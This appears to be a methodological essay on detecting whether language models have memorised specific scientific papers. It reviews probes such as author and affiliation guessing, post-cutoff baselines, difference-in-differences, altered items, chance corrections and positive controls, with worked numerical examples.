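Some of these matches could come from the model repeatedly naming big universities. For articles in *Physical Review B*, ChatGPT 4o-mini answered "University of California, Berkeley" 1,845 times, which matched the first author in 26 cases. To check whether such habits explained the 13.6%, Thelwall randomly reassigned the model's guesses among the most cited articles, and only 1.2% then matched.

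The success rate after shuffling is approximately

Σₐ q(a) × r(a)

where q(a) is the share of guesses that name institution a, and r(a) is the share of articles with an author there. This is how often the model would be right if it named the same institutions equally often but without regard to the article. Since 13.6% is far above 1.2%, the model's guesses must depend on the article.

But the model's guesses may depend only on an article's topic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the articles are about particle physics and half of those have an author at the CERN laboratory. A model that answers "CERN" for every particle physics article will be right half of the time without remembering any of them. If the researcher shuffles the guesses among all the articles, the "CERN" guesses will be right only 2.5% of the time. This large drop would show that the model associates CERN with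 particle physics, not that it remembers the articles. If the researcher shuffled guesses only among particle physics articles, half of them would still be right, and the apparent evidence of memory would disappear.

Thelwall acknowledges that the topic may explain the connection. The results for uncited articles make this more plausible. GPT-4.1 matched an affiliation for 8.0% of them. Its most common guess, the National University of Pharmacy in Kharkiv, Ukraine, was also the most common true affiliation in the group. Texts that discuss these articles must be rare, so the model may well have inferred the university from the subject or wording of the abstracts.

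### Authors

Questions about authors predicted citations better than the other question types in the tests by Shen and colleagues, but a model can often pick the right author of a paper it has never seen. To measure how often, Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave two models the titles and abstracts of papers from 2024 and 2025. Each paper came with a list of five researchers that included one real author, usually the paper's last author, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

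Asked to pick a paper's author from five people, Qwen2.5-72B chose correctly in 42% of cases when the other four worked on similar topics, and in 69% when they came from random fields. The older Llama 3 70B reached 40% with one set of similar researchers and 37% with a set chosen to be even closer. A model with no memory of the paper would therefore answer correctly around 40% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Even if a model always recognised who wrote the papers it remembered, a correct choice would be only about 2.4 times (1 / 0.42) as likely with memory as without it.

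Memory probably explains little of the 42%. Gloire and Mitra removed papers that matched a preprint from before 2024, and when they checked 200 of the rest, they found an earlier version of only one. They treat Qwen2.5-72B as having a 2023 cutoff, while Shen and colleagues list September 2024, so the model may have been trained on some of the test papers. But Llama 3, whose training data ends in 2023, did nearly as well.

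The models did about equally well whether the right answer was the paper's most published author or its least published one, so fame does not explain their accuracy either. The models apparently matched the paper's subject with what each researcher usually works on, which they can do for anyone whose earlier work they know something about.

Gloire and Mitra first tried asking for likely authors without giving any options, but the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. Naming the right person without a list is therefore much harder than choosing from one. Still, a small test in July 2026 showed that a model can do it without having seen the paper.

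Researchers studied whether models could predict the experiments in four recent papers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as intended. To check whether the models remembered the papers, they gave seven models each title and asked for the authors' surnames. They repeated this four times and kept each model's best result.

| Paper | Authors | Best result | Models with that result |
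|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 6 | 0 correct | All seven |
| *Conditional Misalignment* | 5 | 4 correct | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 |
| *Model Spec Midtraining* | 5 | 1 correct | All except GPT-5.4-nano |
| *Prefill Awareness* | 5 | 1 correct | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

Getting four of the five names right is not clear evidence that the models remembered the paper. Those four people had also worked on *Emergent Misalignment*, a well-known paper from February 2025 with a similar title, but the author the models missed had not. The models had very probably learned about the earlier paper and assumed that its team had written the new one. Niimi found a related mix-up, in which GPT-4.1 combined the author list of a famous paper on generative adversarial networks with a title that matches none of those researchers' papers.

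The single correct names, "Li" for *Model Spec Midtraining* and "Wang" for *Prefill Awareness*, are even weaker evidence that the model remembers the papers. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the five most common surnames in a field cover 15% of its authors, a model that lists those five for every paper would match at least one author on a five-author paper with probability 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. Keeping the best of four attempts raises the chance further if the model varies its list.

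A fairer score would give little or no credit for common surnames or for people who had already published together on the topic. The most informative name is usually that of a new collaborator with a rare surname, because a model could hardly have guessed it, though it could have learned it from a reference list rather than the paper itself.

Knowing who wrote a paper also doesn't imply knowing what is in it. In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, Bezerra and Amancio (2026) asked eight open models why one paper had cited another. When the models received only the two author lists, they did poorly, and they did no better when the cited paper was famous. If the names had led the models to recall and use the paper's contents, they would probably have done better on famous papers. This evidence is limited because a model could know a paper well and still be unable to tell why someone cited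 it.

### Exact results

Numbers in a paper's results are usually harder to guess than its journal or authors. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could reproduce published findings by analysing the original data, and used a memory test to check that it wasn't just remembering the answers. The model reported recalling 14 of 180 studies but gave no effect size within 0.20 of the published one in Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations.

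When the model had the data and the paper, it came within 0.20 of the result in about half of the 169 studies for which it produced a usable estimate, so it could often calculate a result that it could not recall.

This was a demanding test of recall. The prompt did not ask for Cohen's d directly but for a test statistic, its degrees of freedom and the sample size. For a t-test, the usual conversion is

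d = 2t / √df

where t is the test statistic and df the degrees of freedom, which are close to the number of participants. If t is 3 and df is 100, d is 0.60. A model that correctly recalled t but thought that df was 400 would arrive at 0.30 and miss by more than 0.20. It would fail the test even though it had remembered an arbitrary number exactly.

The result is also ambiguous because the model could answer "unknown", and the researchers do not report how many numbers it gave. If a reasonable guess at an effect size had a one in five chance of falling within 0.20, fourteen such guesses would all miss only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). It seems likely, then, that Opus 4.7 often answered "unknown". In that case the test shows that the model had no usable memory of the numbers, not that it confidently recalled wrong ones.

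A model's failure to recall a study's effect size is only weak evidence that the study was missing from its training data. All 180 studies appeared between 2009 and 2018, long before the model's cutoff, and the model very probably trained on the text of some of them.

### When a model reports that it recognises a paper

The researchers behind the July 2026 author test first showed each model a version of the paper with most of the experiments removed, and asked it directly whether it recognised the paper and could recall the missing experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported that they recognised *Alignment Pretraining*, so the researchers excluded both models' results for that paper.

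A reader pointed out that this was impossible, because the paper came out in December 2025, after Haiku 4.5's release in October 2025 and Sonnet 4.6's knowledge cutoff of May 2025. The researchers then ran the author test, in which neither model named any of the paper's six authors, and agreed that their original check was poor. The check had produced no other reports of recognition, so all its positive results were false.

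The design of the check probably contributed to this, because the prompt contained the paper's main finding, and a model can predict some of the experiments from that. A weaker model may then present its predictions as memories. The larger Claude models did not report recognising the paper, although they are generally better at recalling facts. When only the weaker models in a family report recognising a paper, false recognition is a likely explanation.

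The 14 studies that Opus 4.7 reported recalling are different, because the model could have seen them in training. Some of these reports may well be true, but no correct number supports any of them, just as no correct name supported the reports of false recognition. When a model answers "yes", a researcher should ask for a detail that isn't in the prompt.

A "no" is not reliable either. Opus 4.7 did not report recalling the other 166 studies, but a model can learn from a text without being able to identify it later. For people who build benchmarks, a false "no" is a more serious error than a false "yes", because it leaves a contaminated test case in the benchmark, whereas a false "yes" makes them discard a usable one.

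### What makes a detail diagnostic

Arbitrary details that few other texts repeat give the best evidence that a model learned something from a particular paper. A question about such a detail is useful only if a model trained on the paper is likely to retain the detail, since otherwise that model will nearly always answer incorrectly.

Models mostly retain what appears often, so the rarer a detail is, the less likely they are to retain it. GPT-4.1 named the journal for 56.8% of the most cited articles in Thelwall's test but matched an affiliation for only 18.5%. Every reference list includes journal names, whereas affiliations appear almost nowhere except on the paper itself. Page numbers, which are largely arbitrary, were among the details GPT-4.1 got wrong most persistently in the references Niimi collected.

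To see how severe the conflict is, suppose a model recalls a detail with probability k / (k + 50) after it has appeared k times in the training data, and otherwise guesses correctly 1% of the time. These numbers are invented, but any gradually rising curve gives a similar result.

| Appearances in copies of the paper | Appearances in other texts | Correct if trained with the paper | Correct if trained without it | Ratio |
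|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 17.5% | 10.0% | 1.75 |
| 5 | 50 | 52.9% | 50.5% | 1.05 |
| 50 | 0 | 50.5% | 1.0% | 50 |
| 50 | 5 | 52.9% | 10.0% | 5.3 |

If a detail appears five times in copies of the paper and nowhere else, a model that trained on the paper is ten times as likely to answer correctly as one that didn't, but it still fails nine times out of ten. If the detail also appears five times in other texts, the ratio falls to 1.75. With 50 appearances in other texts, the model answers correctly about half of the time, and a correct answer is almost no evidence that it trained on the paper.

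The best details to ask about appear many times in the paper's own text and hardly anywhere else. This can happen when the training data includes several copies of the paper, or when the detail appears on nearly every page. But a detail repeated that often within a paper is usually important, so other people are likely to mention it too.

The reader who noticed the false recognition had written an earlier paper about models that behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. When he asked Claude Fable 5 about it, the model recalled that the paper's specially trained model adds type hints (short notes about the kind of data a piece of code handles) during tests but not in normal use, which nobody would infer from the topic. Its answers about *Alignment Pretraining* were reasonable but read like guesses. The type hints are strong evidence that Fable 5 had learned about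 the earlier paper from some text, but weaker evidence that the text was the paper itself, because the experiment depends on them and any good summary would include them.

Asking about many obscure details can partly make up for poor retention. A model gets a detail like the one in the table's first row right 10% of the time if it trained on the paper and 1% of the time if it did not. With ten such details and independent answers, a model that trained on the paper gets at least two right 26% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a model that did not. At least two correct answers are therefore about 60 times as likely from a model that trained on the paper, although such a model will still usually get fewer than two right.

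Independence is a more reasonable assumption here than for questions about a method, because knowing one arbitrary number doesn't help a model answer the next question. The assumption fails if another text repeats many of the details, such as a code repository that copies a whole table of results. The details should therefore come from different parts of the paper, for example one row of a table, the number of participants who dropped out and the wording of a survey question. A researcher can also search the web for each detail before using it. Finding the detail only in the paper rules out the most obvious other sources, though other text in the training data may still have contained it.

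## Control papers, control questions and chance baselines

Even a well-chosen question gets some correct answers from models that weren't trained on the paper and some wrong answers from models that were. Researchers can estimate how often each happens without training a new model, by testing the model on papers it can't have learned about or certainly has, comparing it with an older model, or changing the question. Each control rules out some explanations of an answer but not others.

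| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from after the cutoff | Memory | Inference, cues and luck, which the researcher can then measure |
| An older model's answers | Guesses that both models can make | Secondary sources, and the newer model's better guesses unless the researcher corrects for them |
| The question without the paper's name | Answers that suit any paper on the topic | Secondary sources that name the paper |
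| Dropping questions that models answer closed-book | Many guessable questions | Guessable questions that the models happened to miss |
| Hiding names and familiar values | Recall that depends on those cues | Recognition from whatever is still visible |
| Altering the item | Credit for repeating the usual answer | Uncertainty about where the model learned the usual answer |
| Correction for guessing | Blind luck | Informed guesses |
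| Papers the model remembers | Misses due to a probe that doesn't work | Misses on papers the model knows less well |

### Papers from after the cutoff

A model's score on papers that appeared after its training data ends is a no-exposure baseline, because every correct answer about them comes from inference, cues or luck. Wen and colleagues saw how scores change near this boundary when they screened papers for their benchmark. For each of 849 papers, they gave Claude Opus 5 only the title up to the first colon and asked for the paper's problem, method, technical approach and findings. Each paper had topped Hugging Face's daily list of popular papers between May 2023 and August 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra scored the answers from 0 to 100 on how well they agreed with summaries of the papers.

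Opus 5's monthly mean score stayed high through November 2025, when it was 87.9, then fell to 52.6 in December. Each month has only 15 to 25 papers, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 35 points. Wen and colleagues place the drop near the model's knowledge cutoff, but Anthropic lists the cutoff as May 2026. Both may be right, because a paper from early 2026 would have had few secondary sources by the time the training data ended. The model may have trained on such a paper and still learned little about it.

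For the benchmark itself, Wen and colleagues excluded every paper on which any of the models scored 80 or more. These are the mean scores on the papers they kept:

| Model | 40 papers, March–April 2026 | 87 papers, May–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.1 | 27.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.8 | 22.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.9 | 13.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Opus 5 can't have seen most of the papers from May onwards, so its 22.7 points on them probably come mostly from inference. For example, one of the earlier papers describes SkillNet, a shared library in which AI agents store, check and connect reusable skills. A model that knows only the name could guess that the paper is about skills and some kind of network, which would earn partial credit.

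If Opus 5 can score about 23 points from a title alone, then about 65 of its 87.9 points for November come from something it learned, either from the papers or from other texts. The December mean is what one would expect if the model knew 46% of the December papers as well as the November ones and guessed the rest, or if it knew all the December papers about half as well.

The baseline varies widely between models, and ability does not explain the difference. In the benchmark, Astra and Opus 5 needed almost the same amount of help to reach a paper's main idea (medians of 71.6 and 70.4 bits), yet Astra scored 1.5 in the title test and Opus 5 scored 22.7, most likely because Astra declined to guess. A researcher therefore needs a separate baseline and threshold for each model. A threshold of 80 catches conspicuous recall, but a paper that a model half remembers could score 60 and stay in the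 benchmark. A stricter rule would exclude any paper that scores higher than nearly all of the model's post-cutoff papers, much like the matched comparison by Cooper and colleagues.

The scores Wen and colleagues list are for Fable 5, but they went on to test Fable 5.1, which has a later cutoff and may remember a few of the earliest test papers. However, if models had benefited from memory, they should have needed less help with the earlier papers, and Wen and colleagues found no significant correlation between a paper's date and how much help a combination of Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Astra needed.

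### An older model as the baseline

Papers from after the cutoff may differ from earlier papers in topic and difficulty. To avoid this problem, a researcher can use the same papers and also question an older model whose training data ends before any of them appeared. The older model's score shows how well it can do on these papers by inference and guessing alone. But newer models usually infer better, so subtracting the older model's score from the newer model's would count that improvement as memory.

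Economists deal with this kind of problem using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that received a treatment with the change in a group that did not. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, applied it to language models in training. They wanted to know how much training on a batch of text improves a model's predictions of that text. They compared saved versions of the model from before and after it trained on the batch, then subtracted the change on text that the model never trained on:

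effect = [Y_after(batch) − Y_before(batch)] − [Y_after(held out) − Y_before(held out)]

Y is the average log-probability that the model gives to the text. The estimate is unbiased under two assumptions, parallel trends and no anticipation. Parallel trends means that, without training on the batch, the model's score on it would have changed as much as its score on the held-out text. No anticipation means that a text has no effect on the model before the model is trained on it. Both assumptions are reasonable when the two versions of the model come from the same training run and texts are assigned at random to the batch or the held-out set. Lesci and colleagues used this method on Pythia, a family of open models, and found that larger models memorise more and forget more slowly.

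Few developers publish saved versions of their models, but outsiders can compare a model with an older released one instead. Suppose the older model's cutoff is the end of 2023 and the newer model's is the end of 2025.

| | Papers from 2024–2025 | Papers from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% correct | 28% correct |
| Newer model | 62% correct | 40% correct |
| Gain | 32 points | 12 points |

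Neither model can remember the 2026 papers, so the 12 points are the newer model's improvement at inference and guessing. The estimated effect of exposure is 32 − 12 = 20 points. If each of the four cells has 200 questions and all the answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 33 points, so the method needs a lot of questions.

Blurred training cutoffs make the estimate too low. If the newer model had trained on a fifth of the 2026 papers, part of its 12-point gain would be memory, and the true effect would be 25 points. The error would be the same if the older model had trained on preprints of a fifth of the 2024–2025 papers. Training on those preprints would break the no-anticipation assumption, as would training on an older paper from another group with the same idea.

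Changing topics usually push the estimate the other way. The newer model's training data covers the research of 2024 and 2025 in general, which helps the model infer what a particular paper from those years did. The data covers less of the research of 2026, so the model's inference improves less on the control papers. Control papers from just after the newer cutoff match the earlier papers best in topic, but they are the most likely to have entered the training data.

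Differences in ability are hard to remove completely because the result depends on the scale used to measure gains. Suppose the newer model raises the score from 80% to 90% on one group of papers and from 50% to 60% on the other. The gains are equal in percentage points, so the estimated effect of exposure is zero. But the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of 2.25 in the first group and only 1.5 in the second. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, warn of a similar problem in studies that use models in place of human participants. They argue that memorisation raises scores in every condition and cancels out of comparisons between them, but only while scores have room to rise.

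Refusals can distort the estimate even more. Suppose the newer model declines to answer whenever it doesn't recognise a paper, and so scores 10% instead of 40% on the 2026 papers. The estimate rises from 20 to 50 points, because the method counts the points lost to refusals as memory of the other papers.

A researcher can check some of this with a placebo test, which compares two groups of papers published after both models' training cutoffs. The estimate should be close to zero. If it isn't, something other than exposure affects the groups differently. Even a perfect estimate would not separate the effect of the paper from that of its secondary sources, since the newer model's training data could include both and the older model's could include neither.

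### Supplying the context in steps

The simplest control question is the same question without the paper's name, as in the ratio with and without the name. A researcher can extend this comparison by adding information step by step and noting when the answers become correct.

Singh, Sarkar and Cohan (2024), in *SCIDQA*, used steps of this kind with 2,937 questions about machine learning papers. Peer reviewers asked the questions, and the papers' authors wrote the reference answers. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, had an average score almost as high without the paper as with it. The average combines measures of textual similarity with ratings by three language models.

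| What GPT-4o received | Average score | Model ratings only |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 48.5 | 63.4 |
| The question, title and abstract | 50.6 | 66.1 |
| The question and the full text | 54.0 | 66.8 |

Singh and colleagues say that GPT-4o may have remembered the papers, but that contamination is hard to separate from other knowledge. The questions may explain much of the result. Singh and colleagues rewrote them to make sense on their own, sometimes adding background from the review. An expert reviewer's question also tends to reveal what the paper did, so a capable model can often write a sensible answer without knowing the paper.

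The scores also have no clear zero point. A fluent answer on the right subject gets some credit even if it is wrong, and nobody measured how much. When GPT-4o received the three most relevant passages of the paper instead of the full text, its ratings fell to 53.1, well below its ratings with no paper. The passages can't have removed information from the model, so they must have changed how it answered.

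The full text raised the ratings by only 3.4 points over the question alone, so even perfect memory of the papers would have been hard to detect. Detecting it would require questions that a model usually gets wrong without the paper and right with it. It would also help to test the model with the title alone before adding the abstract, because the title mainly identifies the paper, while the abstract may contain part of the answer. A sharp rise in accuracy with the title alone suggests that the model has learned something about the paper, provided the title doesn't give away the answer. Researchers can check for this by asking the same question with the title of another paper on the same topic.

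### Dropping questions that models can guess

People who build benchmarks often remove the questions that models answer correctly without the source material. Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026) did this in *RECON* for a test of how well AI systems keep track of facts in long documents. They put all 1,604 questions to three models without the documents. The main evaluation excludes the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of the models answered correctly.

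The documents are invented criminal, medical and financial case files, so no model can have remembered the answers. The 11.8% is therefore a rare direct measurement of how often models answer correctly from the wording, the answer options and general expectations. If the case files had been published papers, many researchers would have attributed the same 190 answers to contamination.

This kind of filter makes errors in both directions. If three models guess blindly among four options, at least two of them are right 16% of the time, so the filter removes some good questions by chance. It also keeps about half of the questions that each model can guess half of the time. Asking each model several times, with the options in a different order, would make the filter more accurate.

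When a probe about real papers uses models to filter out questions answerable from general knowledge, those models must not have seen the papers. Otherwise the filter also removes questions that the models answer from memory, which a study of memory needs. This isn't a problem for a contamination-free benchmark, where both kinds of question are useless.

### Hiding the cues

Another approach keeps the task but hides details that might remind the model of the answer. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* removed authors, model names, years and results from its descriptions of research ideas. This keeps a model from using a well-known name to recall a paper, but an unusual method can identify a paper almost as well as its title does.

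Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, tested how much has to be hidden. They asked nine models to predict properties of molecules, such as solubility in water, from a text notation for the molecules' structure. The three main datasets had been public for years, so the models could have memorised the values. In most experiments the models also received worked examples.

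The task had six versions. The prompt named the property, called it only a "molecular property", or called it a "sample property" and replaced the characters of the notation with others. Busch and colleagues used each of these three prompts with the original values and with values they had reversed, so that the highest became the lowest, and rescaled to between 0 and 100.

They tested whether this stops recall by using 45 boiling points from Wikipedia, many of which the models could demonstrably recall. Hiding the property's name did not help, because the models inferred the property from the examples. Changing the values stopped recall only in the weaker models. Doing both suppressed much of the recall, but only the versions that also disguised the molecules reduced it to chance. Even then, 45 compounds are too few to rule out a small leak. Removing a paper's title while leaving its abstract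 in the prompt is therefore unlikely to stop a model from recognising the paper.

The study's test for memorised numbers is its most useful part for probes about papers. Busch and colleagues asked for values without giving examples, and checked how many answers that matched the true value in one digit also matched in the next. A model that estimates a value may get the first digit right, but the following digits are close to random, so about 10% of the answers that match in one digit also match in the next. If the model recalls the value, nearly all of them do.

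| Values | First-digit matches that also match in the second | Second-digit matches that also match in the third |
|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| Solubility in fat compared with water | 11.6% | 11.0% |
| Energy of small molecules | 17.8% | 7.6% |
| Antiviral potency, from after the cutoff | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Atomic weights | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Boiling points | 81.7% | 83.8% |

The digits of the models' solubility estimates show that the models hardly ever recalled exact values, although the estimates' median correlation of 0.78 with the true values could easily be mistaken for a sign of memory. As Busch and colleagues acknowledge, the test can't rule out less precise memory, since a model that remembers only a rounded value will get the later digits wrong.

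The same test would work for the results in papers if the researcher had enough of them. A model could infer the first 7 in the 44-layer ResNet's error of 7.17% from the results of the other networks, but the last digit is much harder to infer. One result is too few, because a random guess at the last digit is right one time in ten. With a hundred results from comparable tables, getting the last digit right 50% of the time, instead of the 10% expected by chance, would be clear evidence of recall.

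A fall in accuracy after blinding is weaker evidence. When Busch and colleagues hid everything, the correlation of Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions for solubility in fat fell from 0.72 to 0.35. They suggest that such a collapse indicates contamination or shallow shortcuts, but their digit test found no recall of these values, so the model more likely could no longer apply its general knowledge of chemistry. Blinding can also improve accuracy, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Flash's predictions of molecular energy, whose correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.44, apparently because what the model had learned about the property was misleading.

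One of the human studies that Kenny and colleagues adapted taught participants about blood alcohol, which follows a well-documented formula that models have probably learned. They replaced that formula with an invented one, with variables called x1 to x5, and generated new data from it. Models can then get almost no help from memory, but the original subject is gone too, so the method can test whether a model can learn or reason but not whether it remembers a particular paper.

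### Altering the item

A researcher can also leave the cues in and change the facts so that the remembered answer is wrong. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) does this with 30 well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the dates no longer need explaining.

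Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. Most of their errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, solving 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones, so the altered riddles aren't simply harder.

Fascendini and colleagues also measured memory directly by giving the models the first 40% of each riddle and asking them to continue it word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76). Ability alone is unlikely to produce this pattern, since a more capable model should do better on both. However, the models answered without reasoning first, and models that reason first may notice such changes more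 often.

The method also applies to papers. A researcher could describe a modified ResNet block that multiplies the input x by F(x) instead of adding them, then ask a model for the output when F(x) is zero. The correct answer is zero, but a model that relies on what it has learned about ResNet may answer x.

That error would be good evidence that the model has learned the original design, because nothing in the question suggests that design, but it would not show that the model learned it from the paper. The correct answer would be almost no evidence either way, since a model can remember ResNet well and still read the question carefully. Altered items also work only for content that a model can reason about, so changing the number of participants in a study, for example, would not make a useful item.

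### Correcting for chance

When a probe has answer options, some correct answers are luck. The standard correction assumes that a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a probability c of being right. Its accuracy is then p = k + (1 − k)c, which gives

k = (p − c) / (1 − c)

With four options, c is 0.25. A model that gets 70% right therefore knows (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60% of the answers.

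The formula assumes that the model always answers, so it gives the wrong estimate when the model declines questions. Suppose that a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions, declines 30 and guesses blindly on the other 30. It gets 47.5 right on average, and the formula gives an estimate of 30% known. A better estimate subtracts only for the guesses the model made. Blind guessing among four options produces an average of one right answer for every three wrong ones, so the estimate is 47.5 − 22.5 / 3 = 40. This works only if the model never declines a question it knows the answer to.

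Some researchers change the scoring to remove the advantage of guessing. Moharir and colleagues let the models abstain and subtracted 0.2 points for each wrong answer to a question with one correct option. With four options, a blind guess would still gain 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.10 points on average. The penalty would have to be 1/3 of a point to bring this average to zero. Even then, a model may guess just as often, because it doesn't necessarily adapt its answers to the scoring rule.

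Implausible wrong options (distractors) cause a more serious error. If a model can rule out two of the four options without knowing the paper, c is 0.5, and a score of 70% means it knows 40% of the answers, not the 60% that c = 0.25 would give. In the author test by Gloire and Mitra, the nominal value of c was 0.20, but the true value is probably closer to the 42% that Qwen2.5-72B scored. If a model scores 60% on such questions, the estimated share of answers it knows is (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 50% with c = 0.20, and (0.60 − 0.42) / 0.58 = 31% with c = 0.42.

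Distractors can also be too attractive. If the correct answer is surprising and a wrong option is what most papers would have done, a model that doesn't know the paper will do worse than blind guessing, and the formula will underestimate what a better-informed model knows. It is safest to measure c on papers from after the cutoff, using the same question format and the same rules for choosing distractors.

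Sometimes a score is below chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* reports that the small model Qwen3-8B, before any special training, chose the better of two ideas in only about 20% of cases, where random guessing would score 50%. The formula gives −60%, which is meaningless as a share of known answers. Such a score usually points to a problem with the test, such as answers in the wrong format, rather than a lack of knowledge.

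Open questions also need a baseline, even though they have no answer options. The strict rediscovery rate of 19% in *AInstein* is one estimate of c for descriptions of a paper's method.

### Why a miss needs a positive control

A model that fails to answer a question about a paper may not know the answer, or may know it but not produce it in the form the question requires. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) showed how common the second case is during training. They followed 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, through more than a hundred saved versions of OLMo-3-7B. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false questions, with ten wordings for each format.

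If a model stored each fact once and used it everywhere, a fact it could already give in one format should also appear in any other format it had learned to handle. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases, the fact had not appeared in the other format by the time it should have. The rate was 50.3% for a model with 32 billion parameters. Some of these facts may have appeared later in training, so the failure rate in a finished model could be lower.

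Elhelo and colleagues also searched several finished models for the parts that each format depends on. In one typical set of results, switching off the parts behind one fact in one format reduced accuracy on that fact by 29 to 89% in that format, but by no more than 8% in other formats. The formats therefore seem to rely partly on separate stores of knowledge.

Facts that the model first learned to produce, as in open questions, generally carried over to the other formats, but facts it first learned to recognise often did not. A model that fails to describe a paper in free recall might therefore still pick its method from a list. Testing several formats catches more of these cases, but it also gives the model more chances to guess correctly, so the researcher has to test the post-cutoff papers in the same formats.

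Letting the model reason before it answers can also help. Elhelo and colleagues switched off the parts of the model used for one format and found that reasoning largely made up for the loss, because it drew on the parts used for other formats. But reasoning also makes it easier to infer an answer from the title.

When a probe finds no memory of a paper and the reason is unclear, the probe can be tested on a positive control, a paper that the model is known to remember. If it finds no memory of that paper either, the problem lies with the probe. The boiling points and atomic weights served as positive controls for Busch and colleagues. Without them, the near-random digits for the older datasets could have meant that the test could not detect memorised values at all.

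The researcher needs independent evidence that the model remembers the control papers. Choosing papers that the model has already described correctly in the same format would guarantee a good result, so it would prove nothing. If the model can continue a long passage from a paper word for word, that is better evidence. With an open model such as OLMo, the researcher can also search the training data for the papers, though this shows only that the model saw them.

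Famous papers are poor controls for obscure ones. A probe that detects memory of the ResNet paper may still miss a paper with 20 citations, so the controls should match the papers under test in exposure, age and field. Suppose a probe detects memory of 8 of 20 such controls and wrongly reports memory for 2% of post-cutoff papers. The likelihood ratio for a miss is then 0.60 / 0.98 = 0.61, so a miss lowers the probability that the model remembers the paper from 50% to only 38%. If the probe detects 19 of the 20, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.98 = 0.05, and a miss lowers the probability from 50% to about 5%.

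Small sets of controls leave both rates uncertain. If a probe produces no false positives on 20 post-cutoff papers, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With no false positives on 150 papers, the upper limit falls to 2%.

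## Comparing models trained with and without a text

Researchers who control a model's training data can directly measure what a text adds by training some models with it and others without it. This is expensive, so most of these experiments use models far smaller than current chatbots. A cheaper approach is to search an existing model's public training data for the answers to the questions.

### Four hundred models

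To measure counterfactual memorisation, Zhang and colleagues compared models trained with and without each of about two million documents. For each of three collections (news, general web pages and Wikipedia), they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so they could score every document in a collection using the same 400 models. Removing one document at a time would have taken millions of training runs.

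The documents with the highest scores were mostly unusual in form, such as tables, lists, text in capitals and pages in several languages. One news report in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that accuracy in predicting its tokens was 65 percentage points higher for models trained on it than for models that weren't. Ordinary reports of particular events came next, with 0.28 for a story about a suspended Texas student. A notice about stock options, one of many that differ only in names and numbers, scored 0.04. Badly garbled text also scored low, because even models trained on it couldn't predict it.

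With random training subsets, a model trained without a document may still have trained on others that contain the same passage. If there are k such documents, the probability that it trained on at least one of them is 1 − 0.75ᵏ, which is 76% for five documents and 99.7% for twenty. Nearly all the models trained without a famous paper would therefore have trained on secondary sources about it, and the score would measure only what the paper adds to them.

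Zhang and colleagues also measured how much training on one document improves predictions of another, which they call counterfactual influence. Training on a news agency's story about Pope Benedict's memoirs raised accuracy on that story by 0.17 and on another website's nearly identical version by 0.12. For two differently worded reports of the same turkey recall, the figures were 0.21 and 0.04. If the second document were a question about a paper, the same method could measure how much the paper and each tutorial contributed to the answer. If many texts contained the same information, though, the measured influence of each would be small. The strong influences they found mostly involved overlapping text, but they suspect that larger models would show influence between documents that share only their meaning.

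### Invented documents

Other texts repeat what real papers contain, so some researchers invent the content, which means the only secondary sources are those they write themselves. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write about them in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the documents, and the researchers left out of the tests any questions it could answer without seeing the documents. They then continued training several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text.

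In one experiment they trained on two-thirds of the events and held out the rest. These are the results of Llama 3.1 8B on four-option questions:

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training data | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Held-out events | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The model improved almost as much on events it had never seen as on events it was trained on. The gains differ by 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 4 if the questions are independent, so the difference is not clear evidence that the model learned the particular facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that it mainly learned general patterns in the invented documents.

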